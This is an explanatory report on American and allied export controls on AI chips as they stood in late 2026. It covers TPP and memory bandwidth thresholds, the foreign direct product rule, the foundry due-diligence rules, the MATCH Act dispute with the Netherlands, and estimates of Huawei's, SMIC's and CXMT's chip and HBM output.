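| B200 | 36,000 | 171% | 8,000 | 123% |

The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 because it uses the same processor, though its memory is faster and larger. The MI325X can perform about 1,307 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 20,900, less than half a per cent below the limit. The B200, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, is well over both limits.

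The MI325X is so close to the limit that officials very probably chose 21,000 to include it, much as they had fitted the August 2000 computer threshold to a particular machine. The limit also separates two product generations, because Nvidia and AMD sold no data-centre chip rated between the MI325X and Blackwell.

The second threshold is looser than the limits of April 2025. Nine months earlier, the government had stopped sales of the H20 because of its memory bandwidth, even though the chip has less than a sixth of the H200's TPP and slower memory. The reported limit then was 1,400 gigabytes per second, and chips with more than four times that bandwidth are now eligible for case-by-case review.

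The policy defines total memory bandwidth broadly, to include both HBM in the same package as the processor and ordinary graphics memory elsewhere on the board. A designer can leave out memory that the chip reaches over its external links, but must then count that traffic as interconnect bandwidth. The policy doesn't limit interconnect bandwidth, so a chip could in theory get extra memory speed that way. However, external links are usually much slower than HBM, and applicants must report the interconnect figure, so BIS can refuse an application that looks suspicious. Applicants must also report the memory capacity inside the package and the chip's peak power consumption.

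### The thresholds in December 2026

| Item | Threshold | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Any AI chip | TPP of 4,800 or more | Falls under 3A090.a |
| Data-centre chip | TPP of 1,600 or more, with a density of 5.92 or more | Falls under 3A090.a |
| Data-centre chip | TPP from 2,400 to below 4,800, with a density from 1.6 to below 5.92 | Falls under 3A090.b |
| Data-centre chip | TPP of 1,600 or more, with a density from 3.2 to below 5.92 | Falls under 3A090.b |
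| HBM sold separately | More than 2 GB/s per mm² | Falls under 3A090.c |
| Chip exported from the United States to China | TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s | Case-by-case review, if the exporter meets the conditions |

The speed and density thresholds in the first four rows date from October 2023. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security revised paragraph a and added a note to it, in the rule that set out the duties of foundries and packagers.

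The November 2026 rule amended the control list again. The summary of changes in the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), mentions new requirements for data centres, five more countries, and foundries and packagers, but no new speed, density or memory threshold. Following an executive order, BIS now writes "Super Intelligence", or SI, where it used to write AI.

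*Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a guide to the rule by the law firm Holland & Knight, lists several provisions that the rule removed, including the control list entry for AI model weights and a licence exception called Low Processing Performance. BIS had created both in January 2025 as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which it never enforced. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the new limit of 12 million TPP for data centres with Chinese customers applies to the chips in 3A090 but not to HBM. HBM is memory and does none of the calculations that TPP counts.

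### Short numbers and nominal speed

TPP is a chip's peak speed multiplied by bit length, but a developer cares about how quickly the chip can train or run a model. The two can diverge when chips and models change the bit length they use.

One problem with TPP is that a designer can raise it by improving only a chip's speed with very short numbers. In an eight-chip server, Nvidia's B200 and its successor, the B300, each perform about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 36,000. With 4-bit numbers, the B200 reaches 9,000 trillion operations per second, which gives the same TPP, while the B300 reaches about 13,500 trillion. The exporter must use the highest result, so the B300's TPP is 54,000. That is 50 per cent higher than the B200's, although the B300 calculates no faster for a customer whose model needs 8-bit numbers.

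The opposite error may matter more, because developers are learning to use shorter numbers, which let an unlisted chip do more useful work with the same TPP. The threshold has in effect become looser, although BIS has not changed it. A chip with a TPP just under 4,800 can do about 300 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers, 600 trillion with 8-bit numbers, or 1,200 trillion with 4-bit numbers if it has circuits for them. In 2022 most developers trained large models with 16-bit numbers. DeepSeek later did much of the training of V3 with 8-bit numbers, and many companies run finished models with 4-bit ones.

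### Running a model needs fast memory

Calculation and memory affect different stages of a language model's work. The model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. It can process all the tokens in a user's question together, and the chip's calculating speed usually limits how fast it does this. The model then writes its answer one token at a time. For each token, the chip must read from memory all the model's parameters, which are the numbers set during training.

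The table shows the shortest possible time for each of three tasks using a model with 70 billion parameters. Each parameter is stored in 8 bits, so the model fills 70 gigabytes. A chip needs about two operations per parameter to process a token. The times assume that the chips run at their peak speeds and read only the model from memory.

| Task | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| Read a question of 1,000 tokens | 71 ms | 473 ms |
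| Write one token for one user | 21 ms | 18 ms |
| Write one token for each of 200 users | 21 ms | 95 ms |

The H20 is much slower than the H100 at reading the question because it calculates more slowly. With one user, it writes the answer slightly faster, since it can read the model's 70 gigabytes of parameters from memory in less time. A company that serves many users can read the parameters once and use them for everyone, but the number of calculations rises with each user, and the H100 is faster once there are more than about 44 users.

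In real systems, each conversation also takes up memory, and an H100 has only 10 gigabytes left after it loads this model, while an H20 has 26. Engineers can also use one group of chips to read questions and another to write answers, and the H20 suits the second job well. A restriction based on TPP therefore limits training more than inference, the running of a finished model. Inference became more important from late 2024, when companies released "reasoning" models that write thousands of tokens before they answer. Its growing importance is the best argument for limits on memory bandwidth, but developers can weaken their effect by storing a model's parameters in fewer bits, so that the chip has less memory to read.

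### Many chips below the line

A buyer can also link weaker chips, much as universities and laboratories linked personal computers in the 1990s. On peak calculating speed alone, it takes 6.7 H20s to match one H100. Together, those H20s would use up to about 2,700 watts, compared with 700 for the H100, and they would lose some speed communicating with each other. But the H20 works quite well in groups because it has fast links, which Nvidia was free to keep after 2023.

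The performance density rule discourages this by making each weak chip expensive to manufacture. Matching an H100 with H20s takes almost seven times as much advanced silicon. A buyer with plenty of money and electricity may still accept the cost. The rule also doesn't apply to chips below 1,600 TPP. If Nvidia cut the H100's design into ten pieces and sold each as a separate chip, every piece would have a TPP of about 1,580 and need no licence under 3A090. Each piece would need its own package, because the exporter would have to add together the ratings of pieces that shared one. The links between separate packages would be slower and use more power than links within a package.

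### Did the 2023 thresholds end legal redesign?

The October 2023 rule largely ended the practice of redesigning training chips to avoid the controls. The H800, designed before the rule, had all of the H100's calculating speed for AI, whereas the H20, designed after it, had 15 per cent. No later Nvidia product available to Chinese customers without a licence came close to the H100, and the density limit prevented Nvidia from designing one that did.

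As a description of what Nvidia did afterwards, the view is wrong. The company went on making products for the space below the limits:

- The RTX 4090 D was a gaming card with a TPP of about 4,700, down from about 5,300 for the standard version.
- The RTX 5090 D, released in January 2025, had a TPP of about 4,750, compared with 6,700 for the standard card.
- After the letters of April 2025, Nvidia released a second version of the RTX 5090 D with its memory bandwidth cut from 1,792 to 1,344 gigabytes per second.
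- The RTX Pro 6000D, a card for servers and workstations, had ordinary graphics memory with a reported bandwidth of 1,398 gigabytes per second, 2 below the reported limit of 1,400.

The density limits don't apply to chips that their makers neither design nor market for data centres, such as those in gaming cards. Such a chip needs a licence only if its TPP is 4,800 or more. Nvidia could therefore sell a gaming card with twice the H20's calculating speed, though the card lacked the H20's fast links and large memory.

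The H20's sales are the strongest evidence that TPP does not capture everything customers want from a chip. Nvidia recorded $4.6 billion of H20 sales in the quarter that ended in April 2025, before the licence requirement stopped them, even though the chip has only 15 per cent of the H100's speed. The RTX Pro 6000D did much worse. Chinese companies showed little interest in it, and in September 2025 their government reportedly told them to stop testing and ordering it. The limits on memory may have weakened demand by making the chip less useful, but the government's preference for Chinese chips makes this hard to judge.

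The January 2026 policy discourages redesign differently, through a sales condition. For each product, the total TPP that an exporter ships to China can't exceed half the total it has shipped to American customers for use in the United States. A chip made only for China would have no American sales, so its quota would be zero. Nvidia could design a chip with a TPP of 20,999 and memory bandwidth just below 6,500 gigabytes per second, but it would have to sell the chip in the United States before the chip could qualify for case-by-case review.

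## How does one country bind chip suppliers in others?

No supplier regime has adopted the American thresholds for AI chips. The Wassenaar Arrangement would be the obvious place for them because its list already covers fast computers, but its 42 members, including Russia, decide by consensus. The United States therefore relies mainly on its own law, which it applies to foreign companies that use American technology. Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls*, a legal summary of the October 2022 rule, noted that the rule differed from most earlier export controls because it was adopted by a single government, was aimed at a single country, and covered essentially commercial goods.

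### Why the thresholds are not on Wassenaar's list

In January 2024 the European Commission referred to reports that Russia had blocked Wassenaar controls on emerging technologies, according to National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026). Wassenaar's members keep their discussions confidential, so outsiders can't tell which proposals Russia stopped or whether another member would have objected anyway.

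Regime members can still agree to loosen controls. Their recent lists raised the licensing threshold for one common type of industrial laser from 1 to 2 kilowatts, and for rechargeable battery cells from 350 to 500 watt-hours per kilogram. The two tighter controls that National Law Review describes, on DNA synthesizers and a chemical weapons precursor, both came from the Australia Group, which does not include Russia. Two examples are weak evidence, but they are consistent with the view that Russia's membership is a large part of the problem.

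Governments that want new controls have adopted them outside the multilateral export control regimes. In 2024 the United Kingdom, France, Canada and Japan each added quantum computers and some advanced chip technology to their national lists. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rewarded countries with matching controls by letting American exporters send them those items without individual licences.

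The European Union has since gone further and listed AI chips. Its members agreed in May 2025 to control chips with a TPP of at least 6,000, and the Commission added these to the EU list that year. In November 2026 it added data-centre chips with a TPP from 1,600 up to 6,000 if their performance density is at least 5.92. Norway, which is outside the EU, usually copies the list, and Mondaq's *EU Tightens Controls On Emerging Technologies* (2026) expects it to do so again.

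The EU list uses the same figures of 1,600 and 5.92 as the American list, but the two lists still differ. Nvidia's A100 is now on both, while the RTX 4090 gaming card is only on the American one because its TPP is below 6,000 and it isn't designed for data centres. EU governments also don't have to refuse sales of listed chips to China. A European reseller would nevertheless need an American licence to send an RTX 4090 to Shanghai, because American law still applies to the card abroad.

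### The foreign direct product rule, step by step

American export law covers American goods anywhere in the world and everything that leaves the United States. It also covers foreign goods with enough American content, usually 25 per cent, as Mondaq's *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions On Semiconductors And Advanced Computing* explains. A chip made in Taiwan may contain almost no American parts, so the content test would not cover it. The foreign direct product rule depends instead on the technology and equipment the manufacturer used.

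Suppose that a Swiss company designs a data-centre chip with a TPP of 8,000. TSMC manufactures it in Taiwan, and a company in Shanghai orders a thousand. No American company takes part in the sale. To find out whether American law applies, the exporter has to answer four questions:

1. Is the chip on the American list? With a TPP of 8,000 it falls under 3A090.
2. Is it a direct product of American technology? It is if it comes directly from certain American software or technology, or from a plant in which a major component is itself a product of such technology. TSMC uses machines from Applied Materials, and the Swiss engineers probably used software from Synopsys or Cadence. One essential machine is enough, however small its share of the chip's cost.
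3. Does the destination require a licence? China does. Germany normally would not, although the chip would remain subject to American law there.
4. Will BIS approve the sale? Probably not, because a chip shipped to China from Taiwan faces a presumption of denial.

The chip stays under American jurisdiction even when it becomes part of another product, such as a server that a company in Mexico builds, according to National Law Review (2026).

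BIS can also apply the rule to named buyers. In 2020 it did this to Huawei, and TSMC stopped supplying the company that September. In October 2023 BIS added 13 Chinese AI chip developers to the Entity List with a similar condition. A foreign foundry that uses American equipment therefore needs a licence to make chips for these companies, even chips below the thresholds.

American officials have no police powers in Taiwan, but they can fine a company that does business in the United States or cut off its supply of American machines, spare parts and software. A leading foundry could not run for long without them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) wrote that making chips that exceed its thresholds was "extremely challenging" without American technology. The rule works only while that remains true, and it gives every foreign customer a reason to look for equipment elsewhere.

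In December 2024 BIS extended this method to the machines that make chips. One new direct product rule covers certain foreign-made equipment bound for China and other countries under American arms embargoes, and another covers equipment for particular companies on the Entity List. BIS also removed the 25 per cent allowance for some machines, so a single American chip inside such a machine can bring it under American law. It exempted equipment shipped from Japan and the Netherlands, which had their own controls, but not equipment from South Korea or Taiwan.

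### What the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan control

The Dutch controls matter most, because only ASML makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest patterns on a chip. The Netherlands has kept these machines from China since 2019. In 2023 it extended the controls to the best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which use an older technology, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. In September 2024 it took over the licensing of two more DUV models, which BIS had controlled under American law. The Dutch government has resisted American requests to restrict most of the remaining DUV machines, or to stop ASML from servicing machines that Chinese factories already own.

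Japan added 23 types of chipmaking equipment to its control list in July 2023, including machines for cleaning wafers and depositing thin layers. The measure does not name China, but exporters get simpler licensing for 42 destinations, and China is not among them. Like the Netherlands, Japan has not matched the American limits on repairs. Its largest equipment maker, Tokyo Electron, earns an even larger share of its revenue in China than ASML does.

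In South Korea the main item is high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The American direct product rule requires SK Hynix and Samsung to get a licence to sell it to China. South Korea also restricts exports of memory technology, but mainly to protect its own industry's lead. SK Hynix and Samsung also own large memory factories in China that depend on American equipment. At the end of 2025 BIS replaced their standing permission to import that equipment with annual approvals, which gives the United States more influence over them.

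Taiwan belongs to none of the supplier regimes. In June 2025 it added Huawei and the Chinese foundry SMIC to its own list of restricted companies, so Taiwanese firms now need a government permit to supply them. By then, TSMC had made many processors that ended up with Huawei.

### How TSMC's dies reached Huawei

In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart, found a die made by TSMC inside Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processor. Press reports traced the order to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that was not on the Entity List at the time. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo and informed the American and Taiwanese governments. Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei, and BIS put it on the Entity List in January 2025.

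Citing government officials, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in March 2025 that TSMC had made more than 2 million of the dies. A month later Lennart Heim, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, told Reuters that he estimated the number at almost 3 million.

Huawei combines two such dies in a later processor, the Ascend 910C, so two to three million dies would be enough for 1 to 1.5 million processors. Each 910C can perform about 780 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of about 12,500, or 79 per cent of an H100's. On peak speed alone, the dies could provide as much computing power as 800,000 to 1.2 million H100s. The real figure is lower, because some dies fail during packaging and each processor also needs HBM. This is still by far the largest known breach of the chip controls by a foundry.

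BIS gave several reasons in its January 2025 rule why a foundry can fill an order without knowing how fast the chip is. The contract may forbid the foundry to study the design file, and the speed may be hard to work out from the file anyway. The customer can also have a packager combine an ordinary-looking die with others. BIS had told foundries to treat an order as suspicious if the product had high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors, but it later found that chips with fewer transistors could exceed the threshold.

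### Approved and authorised designers

The January 2025 rule required foundries and packagers to presume that an advanced logic chip falls under 3A090. BIS based this presumption on two properties that are hard to hide: the manufacturing process, which the foundry always knows, and the transistor count, which the foundry can check with the packager.

"Approved" designers are companies that have applied to BIS and that a committee of officials has judged unlikely to divert chips. The first list included Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm. A foundry can rely on an approved designer's statement of a chip's performance. BIS keeps a similar list of approved packagers but no list of approved foundries, as WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025) notes.

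"Authorised" designers have a temporary version of the same status and don't need a decision from BIS. Three conditions apply:

- The company's headquarters must be in Taiwan or in a country in Group A:1 or A:5, two American lists of mostly friendly states.
- Neither the company nor its ultimate parent may be based in China or another country under an American arms embargo.
- The company must give the foundry information about its customers, which the foundry passes on to BIS.

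Under the original rule, a designer also had to apply for approval by 13 April 2026 to stay authorised, and it would lose that status 180 days after applying if the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had not approved it. In April 2026, BIS (2026) moved the application deadline to 31 December 2026.

A designer with neither status could still rely on the transistor test, which had a limit of 30 billion, but the test was fairly weak. The H100 has 80 billion transistors, so a chip with 30 billion and the same performance per transistor would have a TPP of about 5,900, which is above the threshold. A chip could therefore pass the test and still need a licence, and the foundry would have little other information to judge it by.

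### What changed in November 2026

The November 2026 rule ended the use of the transistor test for designers in China, Russia and many other countries, including the five newly added ones, and for companies whose ultimate parent is based there. A foundry can now overcome the presumption for these designers only if the designer is approved or authorised. A Chinese designer can't be authorised, so in practice either BIS must approve it or the foundry needs a licence.

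This closed a route that Chinese companies had been using legally. They obtained advanced chips made by TSMC and Samsung through independent packagers without an American licence, according to a Financial Times report cited in Exame's *TSMC e Samsung suspendem entregas à China* (2026). Samsung's Chinese customers included Kunlun, the AI chip unit of the internet company Baidu.

The rule also introduced a worldwide licence requirement for advanced 3A090 chips whose designer is neither approved nor authorised. If such a designer has one of these chips made in Taiwan for a customer in Germany, the foundry needs an American licence to ship it.

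This is a problem for Israel, which has many chip designers. Group A:1 consists of most members of the Wassenaar Arrangement. Israel follows Wassenaar's lists but has never joined, and it isn't in Group A:5 either, so its companies can't become authorised. Taiwan is also outside Wassenaar, but BIS names it separately in the rule. Holland & Knight warn that companies without approved status face immediate disruption. A Dutch start-up can keep working while BIS considers its application, but an Israeli one can't, even though it may pose no more risk.

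TSMC responded by halting some orders for Chinese customers on its 16-nanometre and more advanced processes until they obtain licences, according to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). Most Chinese designers will be limited to 28- and 40-nanometre processes, which are more than a decade old. Publicly, TSMC has said only that it knows of the rules and will comply where they apply.

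The industry mainly complains that the presumption also covers ordinary products. Foundries have used 16- and 14-nanometre processes for about ten years, and the resulting chips go into phones, televisions and cars. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* quotes an unnamed source who expected delays for many developers worldwide, especially start-ups in Asia. TSMC also held some shipments for designers outside China while it checked for compliance.

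BIS had answered part of this complaint in 2025, when it argued that false statements about a chip's performance were "not hypothetical". A narrower rule would again depend on what the customer says. The Financial Times also reported that companies expected BIS to license chips for consumer products. If BIS grants those licenses quickly, the main harm will be a delay, but a phone maker with a fixed launch date could still lose sales.

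### A worldwide licence that BIS never enforced

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was the broadest American attempt to control the chip trade. It required a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country, with exceptions for low-risk buyers, and put countries into three tiers. Eighteen close partners, including Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands, were largely exempt, while China, Russia and other adversaries faced a near-total ban. About 150 countries in between each had a quota of 50,000 advanced processors for 2025 to 2027, according to Globes' *Biden includes Israel in graphics processor export restrictions*.

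Israel and Poland were in the middle tier. Only ten of the EU's 27 members were exempt, and the European Commission objected that the rule treated member states differently. Nvidia argued that quotas would push buyers towards other suppliers. Supporters of the rule answered that chips sold freely to third countries could end up in China, and that the exceptions gave governments a reason to improve their security.

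BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026. It kept the direct product rule for AI chips, which still applies to every destination, so foreign-made products containing those chips remain under American jurisdiction, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). BIS no longer requires a licence for every destination, but it still requires one for some countries outside the arms embargoes.

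### The MATCH Act and the allies' objections

Congress is considering a bill to bring allied controls on equipment into line with American ones. Senators from both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act in April 2026. A related amendment, filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) in June, would have officials identify the equipment and factories that are under American export controls but not under those of allied supplier countries.

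The Senate bill would give the administration 150 days, extendable by 90, to negotiate comparable controls (Zhang, 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools*). If the talks failed and further delay would seriously harm American security, the Commerce Department would have to restrict certain foreign equipment itself. Companies would also need licences to repair machines or update their software at designated Chinese factories, and BIS would normally refuse them. The bill's supporters want to attach it to the annual defence bill, which almost always passes. Congress had not decided by 3 December 2026.

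The Dutch government openly opposes the bill. Its foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said during a visit to Beijing in November that the Netherlands was working to stop it. A Dutch foreign ministry spokesperson told Politico that each country is responsible for its own export controls and that extraterritorial measures are "unacceptable between partners", according to Freedom Bunker's *America’s China Chip Crackdown Pits US Security Hawks Against Dutch Tech Giant* (2026). Germany has objected too. Many European governments see Russia as a more urgent threat than China, so they have less reason to accept the cost.

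The bill's sponsors argue that separate national controls let Chinese companies buy from foreign suppliers what American suppliers may not sell them. They also want American toolmakers to compete on equal terms, because Applied Materials loses sales in China that a Japanese or Dutch company can still make.

Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, sees a double standard because the United States wants to block sales of European machines to China while letting American companies sell AI chips there. A supporter of the bill could reply that selling machines is more dangerous, since a lithography machine can make chips for years while a chip provides a fixed amount of computing power. That distinction is reasonable, but it is harder to persuade an ally to give up sales to China while American firms are still selling there.

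Up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). ASML expects China to provide about 20 per cent of its sales in 2026, down from 29.1 per cent in 2025. Carmakers and electronics companies could also suffer, because China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips and needs DUV machines to expand production.

Roger Dassen, ASML's chief financial officer, argues that a ban would speed up China's development of its own machines. He has an interest in saying so, but some evidence supports the concern. The broker Bernstein estimates that Chinese companies' share of chip equipment sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to more than a quarter in 2026. They gained much of that share while ASML could still sell China most of its DUV machines, so continued sales have not stopped Chinese competitors from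 growing. A ban would probably help those competitors win customers, but it would also deny Chinese chipmakers better machines until domestic ones catch up.

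## How many suppliers can make AI chips outside American control?

Many companies can design AI chips, but manufacturing them depends on a few suppliers. China alone has at least eleven firms that design AI chips, but only one Chinese foundry makes advanced logic chips in volume, and no Chinese firm yet makes high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in volume. The most advanced lithography machines come from a single Dutch company. A common argument against the American thresholds, that too many companies can now make AI chips for any government to restrict them, is therefore true of design but not of manufacturing.

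### Counting the firms at each stage

The table lists the main firms at each stage in late 2026. Much of the information on Chinese firms and on bonding machines comes from a 2026 study of Huawei's chip production by Epoch AI, a research group in San Francisco.

| Stage | Main firms outside China | Do US rules reach them? | Firms in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | At least 5: Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Google, Amazon | Yes | At least 11, led by Huawei |
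| Advanced logic foundry | 3: TSMC, Samsung, Intel | Yes | 1 in volume: SMIC |
| HBM | 3: SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Yes | None in volume; CXMT is sending out samples |
| Advanced packaging | 5: TSMC, Samsung, Intel, ASE, Amkor | Yes | 3: JCET, Tongfu, Huatian |
| Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography | 1: ASML | Through Dutch controls | None |
| Advanced deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography | 2: ASML, Nikon | Partly, through Dutch and Japanese controls | None proven in volume |
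| Etching and deposition machines | 3: Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Yes for the American firms; Tokyo Electron follows Japanese rules | Several, including Naura |
| Machines that bond dies into stacks | 3: Besi, EV Group, Applied Materials | Mostly not | Naura, which showed its first in March 2026 |

American law also formally applies to much of what SMIC makes, because its factories use American machines. But BIS has no practical way to stop SMIC from selling a chip to Huawei. It can only cut off SMIC's supplies, and it has already cut off many of them.

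A chip company needs a supplier at every stage, so the scarcest stage limits how many chips can be made. Eleven Chinese designers share one foundry and compete for the same small supply of memory, so a twelfth designer would not increase the number of chips made. The November 2026 rule will probably increase this competition, because some of the designers that lose access to TSMC and Samsung will turn to SMIC.

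### Who sells AI chips in China?

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, says the company had about 95 per cent of the Chinese market before the controls, according to an Associated Press story in ChinaTechNews' *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China as US export controls* (2026). The table compares two later counts. The 2025 figures come from Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*, which credits them to both the research firm TrendForce and the Chinese news site Guancha. The 2026 figures come from the research firm IDC, via Reuters and The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* (2026).

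| Company | Chips shipped in China, 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,200,000 (55%) | 678,000 (34%) |
| Huawei | 812,000 (20%) | 572,000 (28%) |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 265,000 (7%) | 7% |
| AMD | 160,000 (4%) | Not given |
| Cambricon | 116,000 (3%) | 5% |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 116,000 (3%) | 4% |
| Hygon | 83,000 (2%) | 3% |

The two firms may count differently, but the shift from Nvidia to Chinese chipmakers is clear. IDC found that Nvidia's shipments fell 44 per cent from a year earlier, while nine of the eleven Chinese chipmakers it tracks increased theirs.

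Company executives have described the market differently. Huang said in May that Nvidia's share in China was zero. In September Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said its Ascend chips were outselling Nvidia's in China, though Huawei conceded that Nvidia's share was hard to establish, according to the Russian technology site ServerNews. Huang wants Washington to relax the controls, and Xu wants customers to see Ascend as the standard choice. IDC's count contradicts Huang and doesn't support Xu, at least for the first half of the year. But IDC did not specify which Nvidia chips it had counted, or whether it included smuggled ones.

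Market share in units is a poor measure of who supplied more computing power, because chips differ so much in performance. If all 678,000 were H20s, they would provide as much computing power as about 100,000 H100s. If they were all B300s, they would match 2.3 million H100s. Huawei's 572,000 chips are equivalent to between 290,000 and 450,000 H100s, depending on the mix of models.

Forecasts for all of 2026 vary too. TrendForce predicted in June that foreign suppliers would have 21 per cent of the Chinese AI server market, according to *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026). It expected Chinese chip suppliers to have 56 per cent, and chips that Chinese internet companies design for themselves to have 23 per cent. By August it expected Chinese chips to take 90 per cent of the market. The investment bank Bernstein forecast that Nvidia would have 8 per cent.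 That looks too low if IDC is right, because the 678,000 Nvidia chips IDC counted in the first six months would be about 14 per cent of a year's shipments even if Nvidia sold nothing more. Bernstein may have measured sales in money or left out smuggled chips.

### SMIC without EUV machines

SMIC makes Huawei's newest AI chips on a process it calls N+3. According to Epoch, N+3 fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its newest chips. SMIC can't buy EUV machines, so it prints fine patterns with older DUV machines in several passes, each adding lines between those already there. The extra passes take machine time, and a slightly misaligned one can ruin the chip. Epoch expects SMIC's next process to be only about 20 per cent denser, and doesn't expect the company to get beyond the 5-nanometre class this decade.

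SMIC publishes neither its yield (the share of dies that work) nor its capacity on these processes. A simple model shows why yield matters so much. If defects fall at random on the wafer, then

yield = e^(−defects per mm² × die area in mm²).

Epoch gives the example of a 137-square-millimetre phone chip with a yield of 70 per cent. An 800-square-millimetre die made on the same production line would have a yield of 12 per cent. The table applies the defect rate implied by these yields to Huawei's last two AI processors, each of which contains two large dies.

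| | Ascend 910C (2025) | Ascend 950 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Size of each die | 665 mm² | 400 mm² |
| Dies on a 300 mm wafer | About 80 | About 140 |
| Share that work | 18% | 35% |
| Processors per wafer | 7 | 25 |
| TPP of each processor | 12,500 | 8,000 |
| Total TPP per wafer | About 90,000 | About 200,000 |

Huawei would get more than twice as much computing power from each wafer by making a smaller and slower processor. This is probably why the Ascend 950 is slower than the 910C, the chip it replaces. Many of the 910C's dies came from TSMC, whose yields are better, so Huawei could use a larger die. The true yields are unknown, and designers can save some faulty dies by switching off the damaged parts.

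Analysts disagree about whether SMIC is the main limit on Huawei's AI chip production. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* blames SMIC for failing to expand production on its 7- and 6-nanometre processes, while Epoch thinks memory is the tighter limit in 2026. The calculation above supports Epoch's view. Even at a 35 per cent yield, a million Ascend 950s would take only about 3,300 wafers a month, a small amount for a foundry of SMIC's size. However, Huawei's phone chips and other designers' AI chips use the same production lines, and the yield could be lower.

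### Who makes Huawei's memory?

China has plenty of ordinary memory. CXMT, its largest maker of DRAM (the working memory in computers and phones), has three factories that can each process about 100,000 wafers a month. It earned 9.5 per cent of the world's DRAM revenue in the second quarter of 2026. But Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026), published in late November, found that no Chinese company could yet produce high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in volume.

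HBM is harder to make because the manufacturer has to thin the memory dies, run thousands of vertical connections through them and stack them eight or twelve high. One bad layer can spoil the stack. If each layer had a 90 per cent chance of working, only 43 per cent of eight-layer stacks and 28 per cent of twelve-layer stacks would work.

CXMT has sent samples of HBM3E, a recent generation of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), to several Chinese chip designers. Its yield is reportedly 20 to 30 per cent, compared with about 70 per cent at SK Hynix, and in tests the memory performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3. CXMT planned limited production by the end of 2026 and an expansion in 2027. A smaller company, XMC, has been building an HBM line since early 2024, but nobody has confirmed that the line is producing anything.

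Yet Huawei is selling AI processors with what it calls its own HBM. It designs this memory itself but won't say who manufactures it. The Ascend 950 comes in two versions with different memory. The 950PR, which went on sale early in 2026, has a memory bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes per second. The 950DT, due in the last quarter of the year, has 4.0 terabytes per second, somewhat more than the H100's 3.35.

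Epoch doubts that the 950PR contains HBM because its bandwidth is half that of the older 910C, and a picture said to be of the chip shows memory modules too far from the processor for HBM. Epoch thinks the memory is closer to LPDDR, the low-power type used in phones, which CXMT already makes in large quantities. If so, the 950PR shows only that Huawei found a use for memory that China could already produce. The chip is better suited to processing prompts than to generating answers, which requires faster memory.

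The 950DT's memory is harder to explain, because the chip's bandwidth requires real HBM or something equally fast. Epoch assumes that the memory comes from CXMT, XMC and smugglers. A teardown could settle the question. One of the 910C found memory from Samsung and SK Hynix.

Chinese firms bought about 13 million foreign HBM stacks before the American restriction took effect at the end of 2024, and Epoch expects them to use up the last of these in 2026. From 2027, Huawei's output will therefore depend mainly on how much HBM CXMT can make and how much smugglers can bring in.

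### How many chips will Huawei make in 2026?

Epoch's median estimate is 1.5 million Ascend processors. It worked this out from the memory available for each model:

| Processor | Source of memory | Units | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Chinese, probably not HBM | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | 120,000 |
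| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 880,000 |

Epoch calls its figures for smuggled memory highly speculative. The 240,000 processors with Chinese HBM also look doubtful, given the November report that no Chinese firm makes HBM in volume. Without those processors, the total would fall to 760,000 H100-equivalents.

Other estimates of Huawei's output range from about 800,000 processors to 1.5 million:

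- Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to produce up to 1.6 million Ascend dies in 2026, enough for about 800,000 two-die processors. A copy of the report on the blog of IEEE ComSoc, an engineers' society, adds that the plan counted dies already in stock.
- IDC's count of 572,000 for the first half of 2026 would give about 1.1 million for the year if shipments stayed at that rate.
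- The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei itself expected to ship 1.5 million, according to Epoch.

The published figures for Chinese companies as a group are forecasts. TrendForce expects their shipments of high-end AI chips to rise by more than 83 per cent in 2026. Morgan Stanley put their sales at about $21 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026*.

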